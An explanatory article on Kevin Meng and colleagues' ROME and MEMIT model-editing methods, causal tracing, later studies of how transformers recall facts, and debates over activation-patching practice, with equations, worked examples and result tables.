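# The influence of Kevin Meng's ROME on interpretability and knowledge-editing research

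## What ROME and MEMIT did

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes one fact in a trained language model by rewriting a single matrix of its weights, the numbers set during training. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with causal tracing, a procedure for finding which parts of a model are responsible for recalling a fact. ROME belongs to knowledge editing (also called model editing), which aims to change a model's output about chosen facts and leave the rest of its behavior alone. Researchers want such edits because models go out of date and contain errors, and retraining a large one is expensive.

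Kevin Meng of MIT and David Bau of Northeastern University contributed equally to ROME, which they wrote with Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. Meng was also first author on its successor, MEMIT, which came out later the same year and edits thousands of facts at once.

Both methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, the experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", and checks whether the model continues with the object.

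### The parts of a transformer

GPT models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to the hidden state it receives:

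h(new) = h(old) + a + m

The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. The term m comes from the layer's MLP (also called a feed-forward layer), which processes one position at a time. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix that widens the vector, typically fourfold, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the entries. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the one ROME edits, which returns the vector to its original width.

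A GPT model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last position after the top layer. Since the model passes information only from left to right, anything it has stored about the Space Needle has to move by attention from the tokens of the name to the token "downtown" before it can affect the answer, and causal tracing tracks that movement.

### Causal tracing

The procedure adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Vig, Gehrmann, Belinkov and colleagues had already used it to study gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", then did the same with "man" in place of "nurse". To measure how much of the shift one neuron or attention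 head carried, they reran the nurse prompt with that component set to its value from the "man" run. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

Copying an activation from one run of a model into another is now called activation patching. Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt and copied activations from that run into an intact one. ROME instead damages a run with noise, then tries to repair it by copying in activations from an intact run. For the Space Needle prompt, the method takes three runs.

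1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and the experimenters save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, enough to hide most of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
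3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one position and one layer the experimenters overwrite the hidden state with its clean copy and let the rest of the computation proceed. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried something the answer depends on.

The total effect is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the correct answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run, so it measures how much of the damage is undone by restoring that state alone.

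Meng and colleagues computed both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Hidden states with large indirect effects clustered at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. They also clustered at the last subject token (for the Space Needle, the "le" that ends "Needle") in the middle layers. Restoring a single hidden state at that token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

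They then restored only the MLP contributions or only the attention contributions, ten neighboring layers at a time, because restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. The trace therefore points to a band of layers and gives no reason to think that any one of them stores a fact.

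A further test separated what the MLP layers receive from what they add. The experimenters restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring states in higher layers still did. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between layers. This suggests that the early states only identify the subject, and that the middle MLP layers must process them before the information about Seattle is present.

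Some cases differ from the average. The decisive token is "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, show a similar overall pattern, although attention in their first few layers matters more. The method also needs strong noise because weak noise does too little damage to trace. Later researchers have disputed how much the choice of noise affects the result.

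Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these traces that the middle MLP layers store facts by taking in a representation of the subject at its last token and producing properties of that subject. They proposed that these outputs accumulate in the hidden state and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They added a bolder conjecture, that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers. They based this on a 2021 finding by Sumu Zhao and colleagues that exchanging transformer layers changes a model's behavior very little. The conjecture was their justification for editing a single layer, even though the traces pointed to many.

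### The edit

The idea that an MLP layer works as a memory came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their account, each neuron in the layer has a key and a value. The key is a vector in the first matrix that responds to certain inputs, and the value is a vector in the second matrix that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to study the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, from fragments ending in "substitutes" in the first layer to fragments about television shows in the last. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's most activating fragment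 at most about 3.5% of the time, though this was far above chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description as its starting point.

Meng and colleagues kept the idea of keys and values but no longer matched each memory to a single neuron. They treated the whole second matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, a model from the 1970s. In this model, multiplying the matrix by a key vector returns the associated value vector, as accurately as possible across all stored pairs. The key is the pattern of activity that a subject's name produces inside the MLP layer, and the value is the layer's output, which encodes properties of the subject. Editing a fact then takes three steps.

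ROME first computes the key, k∗, by running the model on the subject's name after various short random prefixes, recording the activations inside the chosen MLP layer at the last subject token, and averaging them.

ROME then uses gradient descent to find the value, v∗, an output vector that makes the new object likely (for example, "Paris" for the Space Needle) when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. No weights change during this search.

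The last step writes the pair into W. Let K and V hold the keys and values already stored. The new matrix W' has to satisfy W'k∗ = v∗ exactly while keeping the squared error between W'K and V as small as possible. This is least squares with an equality constraint. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, gives (W' − W)KKᵀ = Λk∗ᵀ, and writing C for KKᵀ leads to the update rule:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

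The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value the old matrix returns. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Because the keys a model stored in training are unknown, Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. One edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single GPU.

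For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The subject's key is k∗ = (1, 0), and the edit should map it to v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still maps (0, 1) to itself. But it maps a third key, (0.6, 0.8), to (0, 1.4), because that key overlaps with k∗ by 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the correction, even though it wasn't the target of the edit.

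In a real model, too, the edit shifts the output for any key k by Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, so subjects whose names produce similar activity interfere with one another. The factor C⁻¹ limits this interference by steering the change away from directions common in ordinary text, but it cannot remove it where two keys truly overlap.

To check the storage hypothesis, Meng and colleagues applied the edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and they generalized best to new wordings at layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the traces show where facts are stored, but later work on choosing the edit layer has challenged that inference. They also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where attention mattered most in the traces, to make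 the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then completed the training sentence correctly, but when prompted for what the tower stands across from, it output "the Eiffel Tower". The ROME-edited model output "St. Peter's Basilica".

### CounterFact and the first scores

On the project's website, Meng and colleagues describe the contrast in that last example as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it. Testing only the edited sentence isn't enough to measure this difference, so researchers score three properties. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt it was made for, generalization is whether it also works on paraphrases, and specificity is whether unrelated or neighboring facts stay the same.

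An older test set, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), covers all three, but it tests specificity with a randomly chosen fact that few edits would affect. After single edits, the specificity scores of all the methods compared are within two points of each other. Meng and his colleagues therefore built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each contains a false fact that the model initially rates as unlikely, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and is used to test whether the model still places the Turkish Historical Society and similar bodies in Ankara. Because the new fact is false, the model cannot succeed by recalling something it had already learned.

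The scoring is lenient in that an edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would generate some third word. The specificity score likewise depends only on whether the true object remains more probable than the new one for each neighbor.

ROME's baselines included ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer and a constrained version that keeps every weight close to its old value. The other baselines came from three earlier attempts at editing. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), De Cao, Aziz and Titov trained a hypernetwork, a second network that predicts the weight update for a given edit. They found that its updates concentrated on a small subset of the model's components, an early hint that facts might be stored in specific places. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) by Eric Mitchell and colleagues, is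 also a learned editor and transforms the gradient that fine-tuning would use. Such editors apply an edit in about a tenth of a second but need hours or days of training beforehand.

The third attempt is closest to ROME in its general approach. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express a fact in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They raised each MLP neuron gradually from zero to its actual value, added up the effect on the probability of the right answer, and kept the neurons that mattered across many phrasings of the fact, about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Most of the neurons were in the top layers, which seems to conflict with ROME's focus on the middle layers. But Dai and colleagues examined only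 the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer, so their method could not have found a site at the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues reported these scores for single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a method that fails on any one of them scores low overall.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
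|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could make the model give the new answer to the edited prompt. Fine-tuning also changed the answers for neighboring subjects, while constrained fine-tuning protected those answers but generalized poorly to paraphrases. ROME lost less than three points of specificity and still generalized. On GPT-J its overall score was 91.5, against 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning and 63.2 for MEND. Training MEND on CounterFact itself did not help, because generalization rose to 97.0 but specificity fell to 5.5. The knowledge-neuron method barely changed the model's answers, with an efficacy of 28.7, but it had been designed for BERT and was run here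 with default settings.

ROME's lead depends on the test. On zsRE, a version of MEND trained for that data scored 99.3 on paraphrases, while ROME scored 88.1. Fifteen volunteers also compared passages generated after ROME edits with passages generated after constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency measure did not detect. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so altering both takes two edits.

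### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues presented it more as a tool for studying how models store facts than as a practical editor. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to extend the approach to many facts. Unlike ROME, MEMIT solves for a batch of facts together and divides the change among several layers.

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, chosen using the freezing test described above, where disabling the MLP layers made a large difference up to about layer 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a target hidden state at layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model produce the new object. MEMIT then changes layer 3 to cover a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target. It recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to cover a fifth of what remains, and continues in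 this way until layer 8 covers the rest.

Within each layer, the new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and the values wanted for them form the columns of M₁. ROME demanded that its one new pair fit exactly. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together, and the solution is to add this matrix to the layer's existing weights W₀:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the error the old weights make on the new facts, and C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old memories count. In the two-dimensional example above, with C₀ as the identity, this formula moves the edited key only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) shifts to (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.4). The experiments show this compromise too. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalizes better than MEMIT and is slightly less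 specific, which "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" attributes to ROME's exact constraint.

The ranking reverses when many facts are edited. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. MEMIT reached an efficacy of 96.7 and a paraphrase score of 89.7, and its specificity was 26.6, compared with 27.0 for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, reached an efficacy of 21.0, below the unedited model's 26.4, and its specificity fell to 0.9. Fine-tuning had an efficacy of 69.6, and MEND had 19.4. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT's overall score was 85.8 and ROME's was 50.3. ROME had begun to degrade at 32 edits, an early sign of the damage from repeated edits that later benchmarks measure.

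ROME and MEMIT differed in two ways in this comparison. ROME made its edits one at a time in a single layer, while MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts in one batch across six layers. Further runs varied where MEMIT made its update. Spreading it over more of the middle layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while moving it to late MLP layers or to attention made the results considerably worse. These runs don't show how much of MEMIT's advantage came from inserting the facts in a single batch.

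## Experiments on how a model recalls a fact

ROME's traces indicated which layers of a GPT model add information about a subject, but not how the model then arrives at one particular answer. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to produce the owner and none of the other information it has stored about the company. Meng and colleagues had supposed that attention in the higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this step directly in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that each model already completed correctly.

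### Attention knockout

Only attention moves information between token positions, so experimenters can block transfers to find out which ones matter. An attention head scores every position it can read from, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and reads from each position in proportion to its weight. Attention knockout sets the score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. This makes the weight zero, so the later position can't read from the earlier one in that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information stopped at one layer might cross at another nearby.

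Causal tracing corrupts the input and identifies hidden states that restore the answer, so it shows where useful information is present. Knockout leaves the input intact and shows when information has to move between positions. The two methods can pick out different layers without contradicting each other, because a hidden state may contain the answer many layers before that information reaches the last position.

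When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which mostly express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. The order was the same in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

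### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's hidden state contains by the time the last position uses it. They passed the state through the matrix that normally converts the model's final state into token scores, then looked at the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They measured how much the state held about the subject by the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words, and called this share the attributes rate.

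At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Little of this came from the embeddings, since averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gave a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. To find the source, Geva and colleagues zeroed the contributions of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at the last subject token and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Canceling early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88%, while canceling attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They call this process enrichment, in which the MLP layers add many properties of the subject, regardless of which one is needed to complete the prompt.

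Enrichment alone doesn't single out the correct answer, which ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average in the subject's state. Geva and colleagues read the attention layers' contributions to the last position in the same way and counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked token matched the model's eventual prediction. At least one attention layer extracted the answer in 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject more than halved the attention figure, as did preventing it from attending to the non-subject positions. Feeding the attention layers a subject state from an early layer, before enrichment was complete, reduced extraction by up to half.

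Recall in these models thus has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation at its last token.
2. The relation reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching property from the subject's representation.

This agrees with ROME that MLP layers matter at the last subject token and that attention later carries information to the end of the prompt. But ROME's traces and best edits favored the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas Geva and colleagues found that the early layers also supply facts. Their measure is broader than ROME's, though. The attributes rate counts any word related to the subject, so an 88% fall shows that early layers build up information about Iron Man in general, but doesn't establish that a given fact is stored there. A team at Google DeepMind later found evidence for early lookup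 in a narrower case, representing the recall of sports played by athletes with two-token names with a simplified model made of MLP layers 2 to 6.

The second correction is Geva and colleagues' finding that attention weights also hold some facts. They combined each head's weights with the embedding matrix to get a table that scores every possible output token for each input token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's table listed the answer among the top ten outputs for a token of the subject's name. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly between layers 24 and 45, and the most frequently used heads each encoded hundreds of them. The table is only an approximation, because a head in a running model reads enriched states rather than raw embeddings. The check found no such head for most extractions, so the result makes attention a second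 store of facts alongside the MLP layers.

Geva and colleagues name two limits of their methods. The first is that reading an intermediate state through the output vocabulary only approximates what the state contains, especially in early layers. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the attributes rate, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last layers, where the approximation is better. The second is that knockout can miss information that crossed between two positions before the blocked layers, though the transfers it identifies are still necessary.

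### Several contributions to one answer

For nearly a third of the queries to GPT-2 XL, no attention layer ranked the answer first. A likely reason, given in *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), is that a model can reach the right answer by adding up contributions that are each too weak or too unspecific to produce it alone.

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on a small set of hand-written prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, which works because a transformer's final hidden state is a sum that includes the output of every attention head and MLP layer. A word's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is close to a linear function of that state, so it can be split into one term for each head and each MLP layer. Each head's output is a weighted sum over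 the positions it reads, so they could also measure how much a head raised the logit for "Italy" by reading "Colosseum" and how much by reading "country of".

They sorted the heads by how much of each head's effect on the correct answer comes from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. In subject heads, the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie between. MLP layers make a fourth contribution by raising the scores of many answers that fit the relation.

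The first two kinds of head are less selective than one might expect. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head that specializes in sports still significantly raises the score for "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores for a whole category, such as countries, largely regardless of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top few relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which suggests these outputs carry little information about the subject.

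In a made-up example, subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Rome" and "Italy", and relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets the highest total, 4, although each group of heads raised another answer by the same amount. On this account, the model selects the answer partly by addition, whereas Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query that picks out the right property. Both descriptions can be partly true, because mixed heads read the subject and relation together and favor the correct answer.

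The evidence for addition comes from a small dataset and mostly from one model, though Chughtai and colleagues saw similar mechanisms in brief checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Attribution to source tokens is also harder to interpret in long prompts, because information about the subject may already have moved to other tokens.

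### Recall in other architectures

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested whether the GPT findings hold for other model families. They compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. The DeepSeek models were LLaMA or Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further using its larger R1 model (distillation).

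Causal tracing showed the familiar strong effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the distilled Qwen model of the same size, early attention layers had strong effects instead. Choe and colleagues also repeated ROME's freezing test, and its results conflicted with those from causal tracing. They held the attention or MLP output at its corrupted value in the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated, then measured how much of the recovery was lost.

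| Model | Loss with MLP held | Loss with attention held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this test, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test, arguing that information stopped at one attention layer can take another route, while an MLP layer processes each position separately and offers no alternative route. They therefore ran Geva and colleagues' cancellation experiment, using windows of five layers and a scoring rule that also accepted words close in meaning to the expected ones. Canceling early attention did substantial damage in both small Qwen-based models, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B the damage came from canceling early MLP layers.

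Qwen models seem to use early attention more than GPT models do, but the evidence that they store facts there is weaker. Early attention also combines the tokens of a name, so blocking it could deprive the last token of "Mitsubishi Electric" of information about "Mitsubishi" and impair recall no matter where the fact is stored. Choe and colleagues list subject tokenization as one possible cause of the difference. The pattern also doesn't follow model family exactly. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the cancellation test, and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen gave inconsistent results.

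Masked diffusion language models are a larger change in architecture and have a clearer effect. They fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. A GPT model reads only from left to right, so when a prompt begins with the subject, it has to enrich the subject without information about the relation. A diffusion model can use the relation at that stage. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced recall in LLaDA-8B and repeated the main analysis on Dream-7B, replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise as ROME did.

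Guo and colleagues scaled the effect of restoring a component so that 1 meant full recovery of the answer. Restoring the first layer's attention gave 0.238, restoring the next eight MLP layers gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03, much as in ROME's traces. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words in the first layer, 84% of that layer's attention effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another.

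The early MLP layers in LLaDA look up a fact using the subject and relation together. Guo and colleagues confirmed this by using the hidden state at an entity's position to search a collection of facts that contained four relations for each entity. When they removed the information that the first attention layer had added from the relation words, the search still found the right entity every time, but its accuracy in finding the right relation among the four fell to chance.

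The same lookup works from object to subject when the object is visible, but the two directions need separate edits. LLaDA scored 22.4% on reversed questions before editing and 22.5% after a forward (subject-to-object) edit. Adding a reverse edit raised the score to 42.0%, and fitting both edits to several partly masked versions of the statement raised it to 63.2%. A forward edit to LLaDA therefore has the same one-way limitation as ROME's edits, even though LLaDA can read text on both sides.

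### Facts at the level of neurons

Layers and heads are large units, and earlier work on knowledge neurons had suggested that a fact might depend on only a few neurons, about four in BERT. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reexamined individual neurons in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied what each neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what activates it, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

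Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The knowledge-neuron result is consistent with this, because switching off a fact's neurons in BERT made the correct answer less likely but could easily have left it in first place. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. One neuron in layer 28 adds "John" in unrelated prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

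These readings depend on the J-lens, a tool for translating intermediate states into words. It averages Jacobians over many token positions. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one state affect a later one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions corrupt the average with noise, so individual readings can be wrong. The tests that switch neurons off don't rely on the lens and give firmer evidence that facts are distributed.

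Small groups of neurons can still have a large influence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that encode the step from a city to its state, and could change a model's output by steering them. This is compatible with distributed recall, since strongly steering a few neurons may outweigh the effect of the others, while the others can still produce the answer when those few are switched off.

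ROME's edit does not require a fact to be stored in a few neurons either. Each column of the matrix W is the output vector of one neuron, and the rank-one update adds a multiple of the same vector, Λ, to every column whose entry in C⁻¹k∗ is nonzero. A single edit can therefore change the output vectors of many neurons in its layer. It can also change the answer without erasing the old fact from other layers. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

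## Tests of activation patching and of its use for editing

ROME's causal tracing became one of two common forms of activation patching. It corrupts the prompt with noise, while the other form swaps a word for a similar one, as Vig and colleagues had done with "nurse" and "man". Kevin Wang and colleagues developed the word-swapping form in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behavior to a circuit, a group of attention heads that produce it together, including "name mover" heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence.

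Word swapping has since become the standard form of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, copies an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Researchers still credit ROME for the general technique. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites Meng and colleagues for activation patching and applies it to models that control robots.

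Patching can also show what kind of information a hidden state holds. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, used it in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters in a story believe. In each story, two characters fill containers with different drinks without seeing each other, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The experimenters copied the hidden state at the last token of one story into another story with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. A state copied at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the same story. A state copied after layer 56 changed it to "tea", the answer to the story the state came from. The model therefore seems to work out which drink it needs by order of mention,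 and only later retrieves the word. The result held across 80 pairs of stories.

### Noise or another word

By 2023 researchers were using many versions of patching, but nobody had systematically checked whether the choice affected the results. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested whether results depended on three choices: how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure recovery, and how many layers to restore at once.

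To compare corrupting prompts with noise and with word replacement, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts from ROME's data and repeated its experiment on GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighboring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as ROME had reported, but the peak was barely visible with word replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

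Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives misleading results because it produces inputs unlike the model's training data. Parts of the model may then malfunction for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from the indirect-object task. On unaltered sentences, the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. When they replaced one name with the other, the heads kept this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. When they added noise instead, attention to the indirect object fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21. The noise had disrupted the heads themselves as well as removing the information they used.

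A repair experiment supported the same conclusion. The experimenters restored a set of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do. This recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. The two methods also remove different information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves what the two have in common, such as being famous landmarks, while noise hides much of that too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "is the leader of" reveals components that deal with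 the particular politician, but not those that register that the answer should be a country. Some of the extra height of ROME's peak could come from shared information of this kind.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible and adding noise only when no similar name has the same number of tokens. Researchers had already moved toward word replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that ROME's noise had been little used recently, especially because the model can still answer correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker.

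### Probability or logit difference

ROME measured recovery by the probability of the correct answer. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct answer ("Paris") minus that of a wrong one ("Rome"). The same increase in a logit changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to an answer's logit raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 50% to 88%. Probability therefore exaggerates contributions made when the answer is already close to being the model's top prediction.

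This matters for ROME's claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by logit difference, the last token's lead nearly disappears under word replacement and reverses under noise. Part of the concentration ROME reported at the last token therefore comes from its choice of metric. These totals don't show that the middle-layer site is absent, because they include the first few layers, where MLP effects in GPT-2 are large on any task.

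Measuring probability can also miss components that make the model worse. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. After word replacement, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by at most three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the heads when they used probability. When they used a stronger corruption that replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability was about 0.0005 and they missed both heads, but they still found both with the logit difference.

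They recommend the logit difference for this reason, but it can also mislead. A corrupted model usually favors the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately and comparing several metrics.

### Single layers or windows

Meng and colleagues restored windows of ten MLP layers at a time. If each layer contributed independently, the effect of restoring a window would equal the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one by one. Zhang and Nanda tested this by corrupting prompts with noise and measuring probability, as in ROME. The peak effect of restoring a window was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

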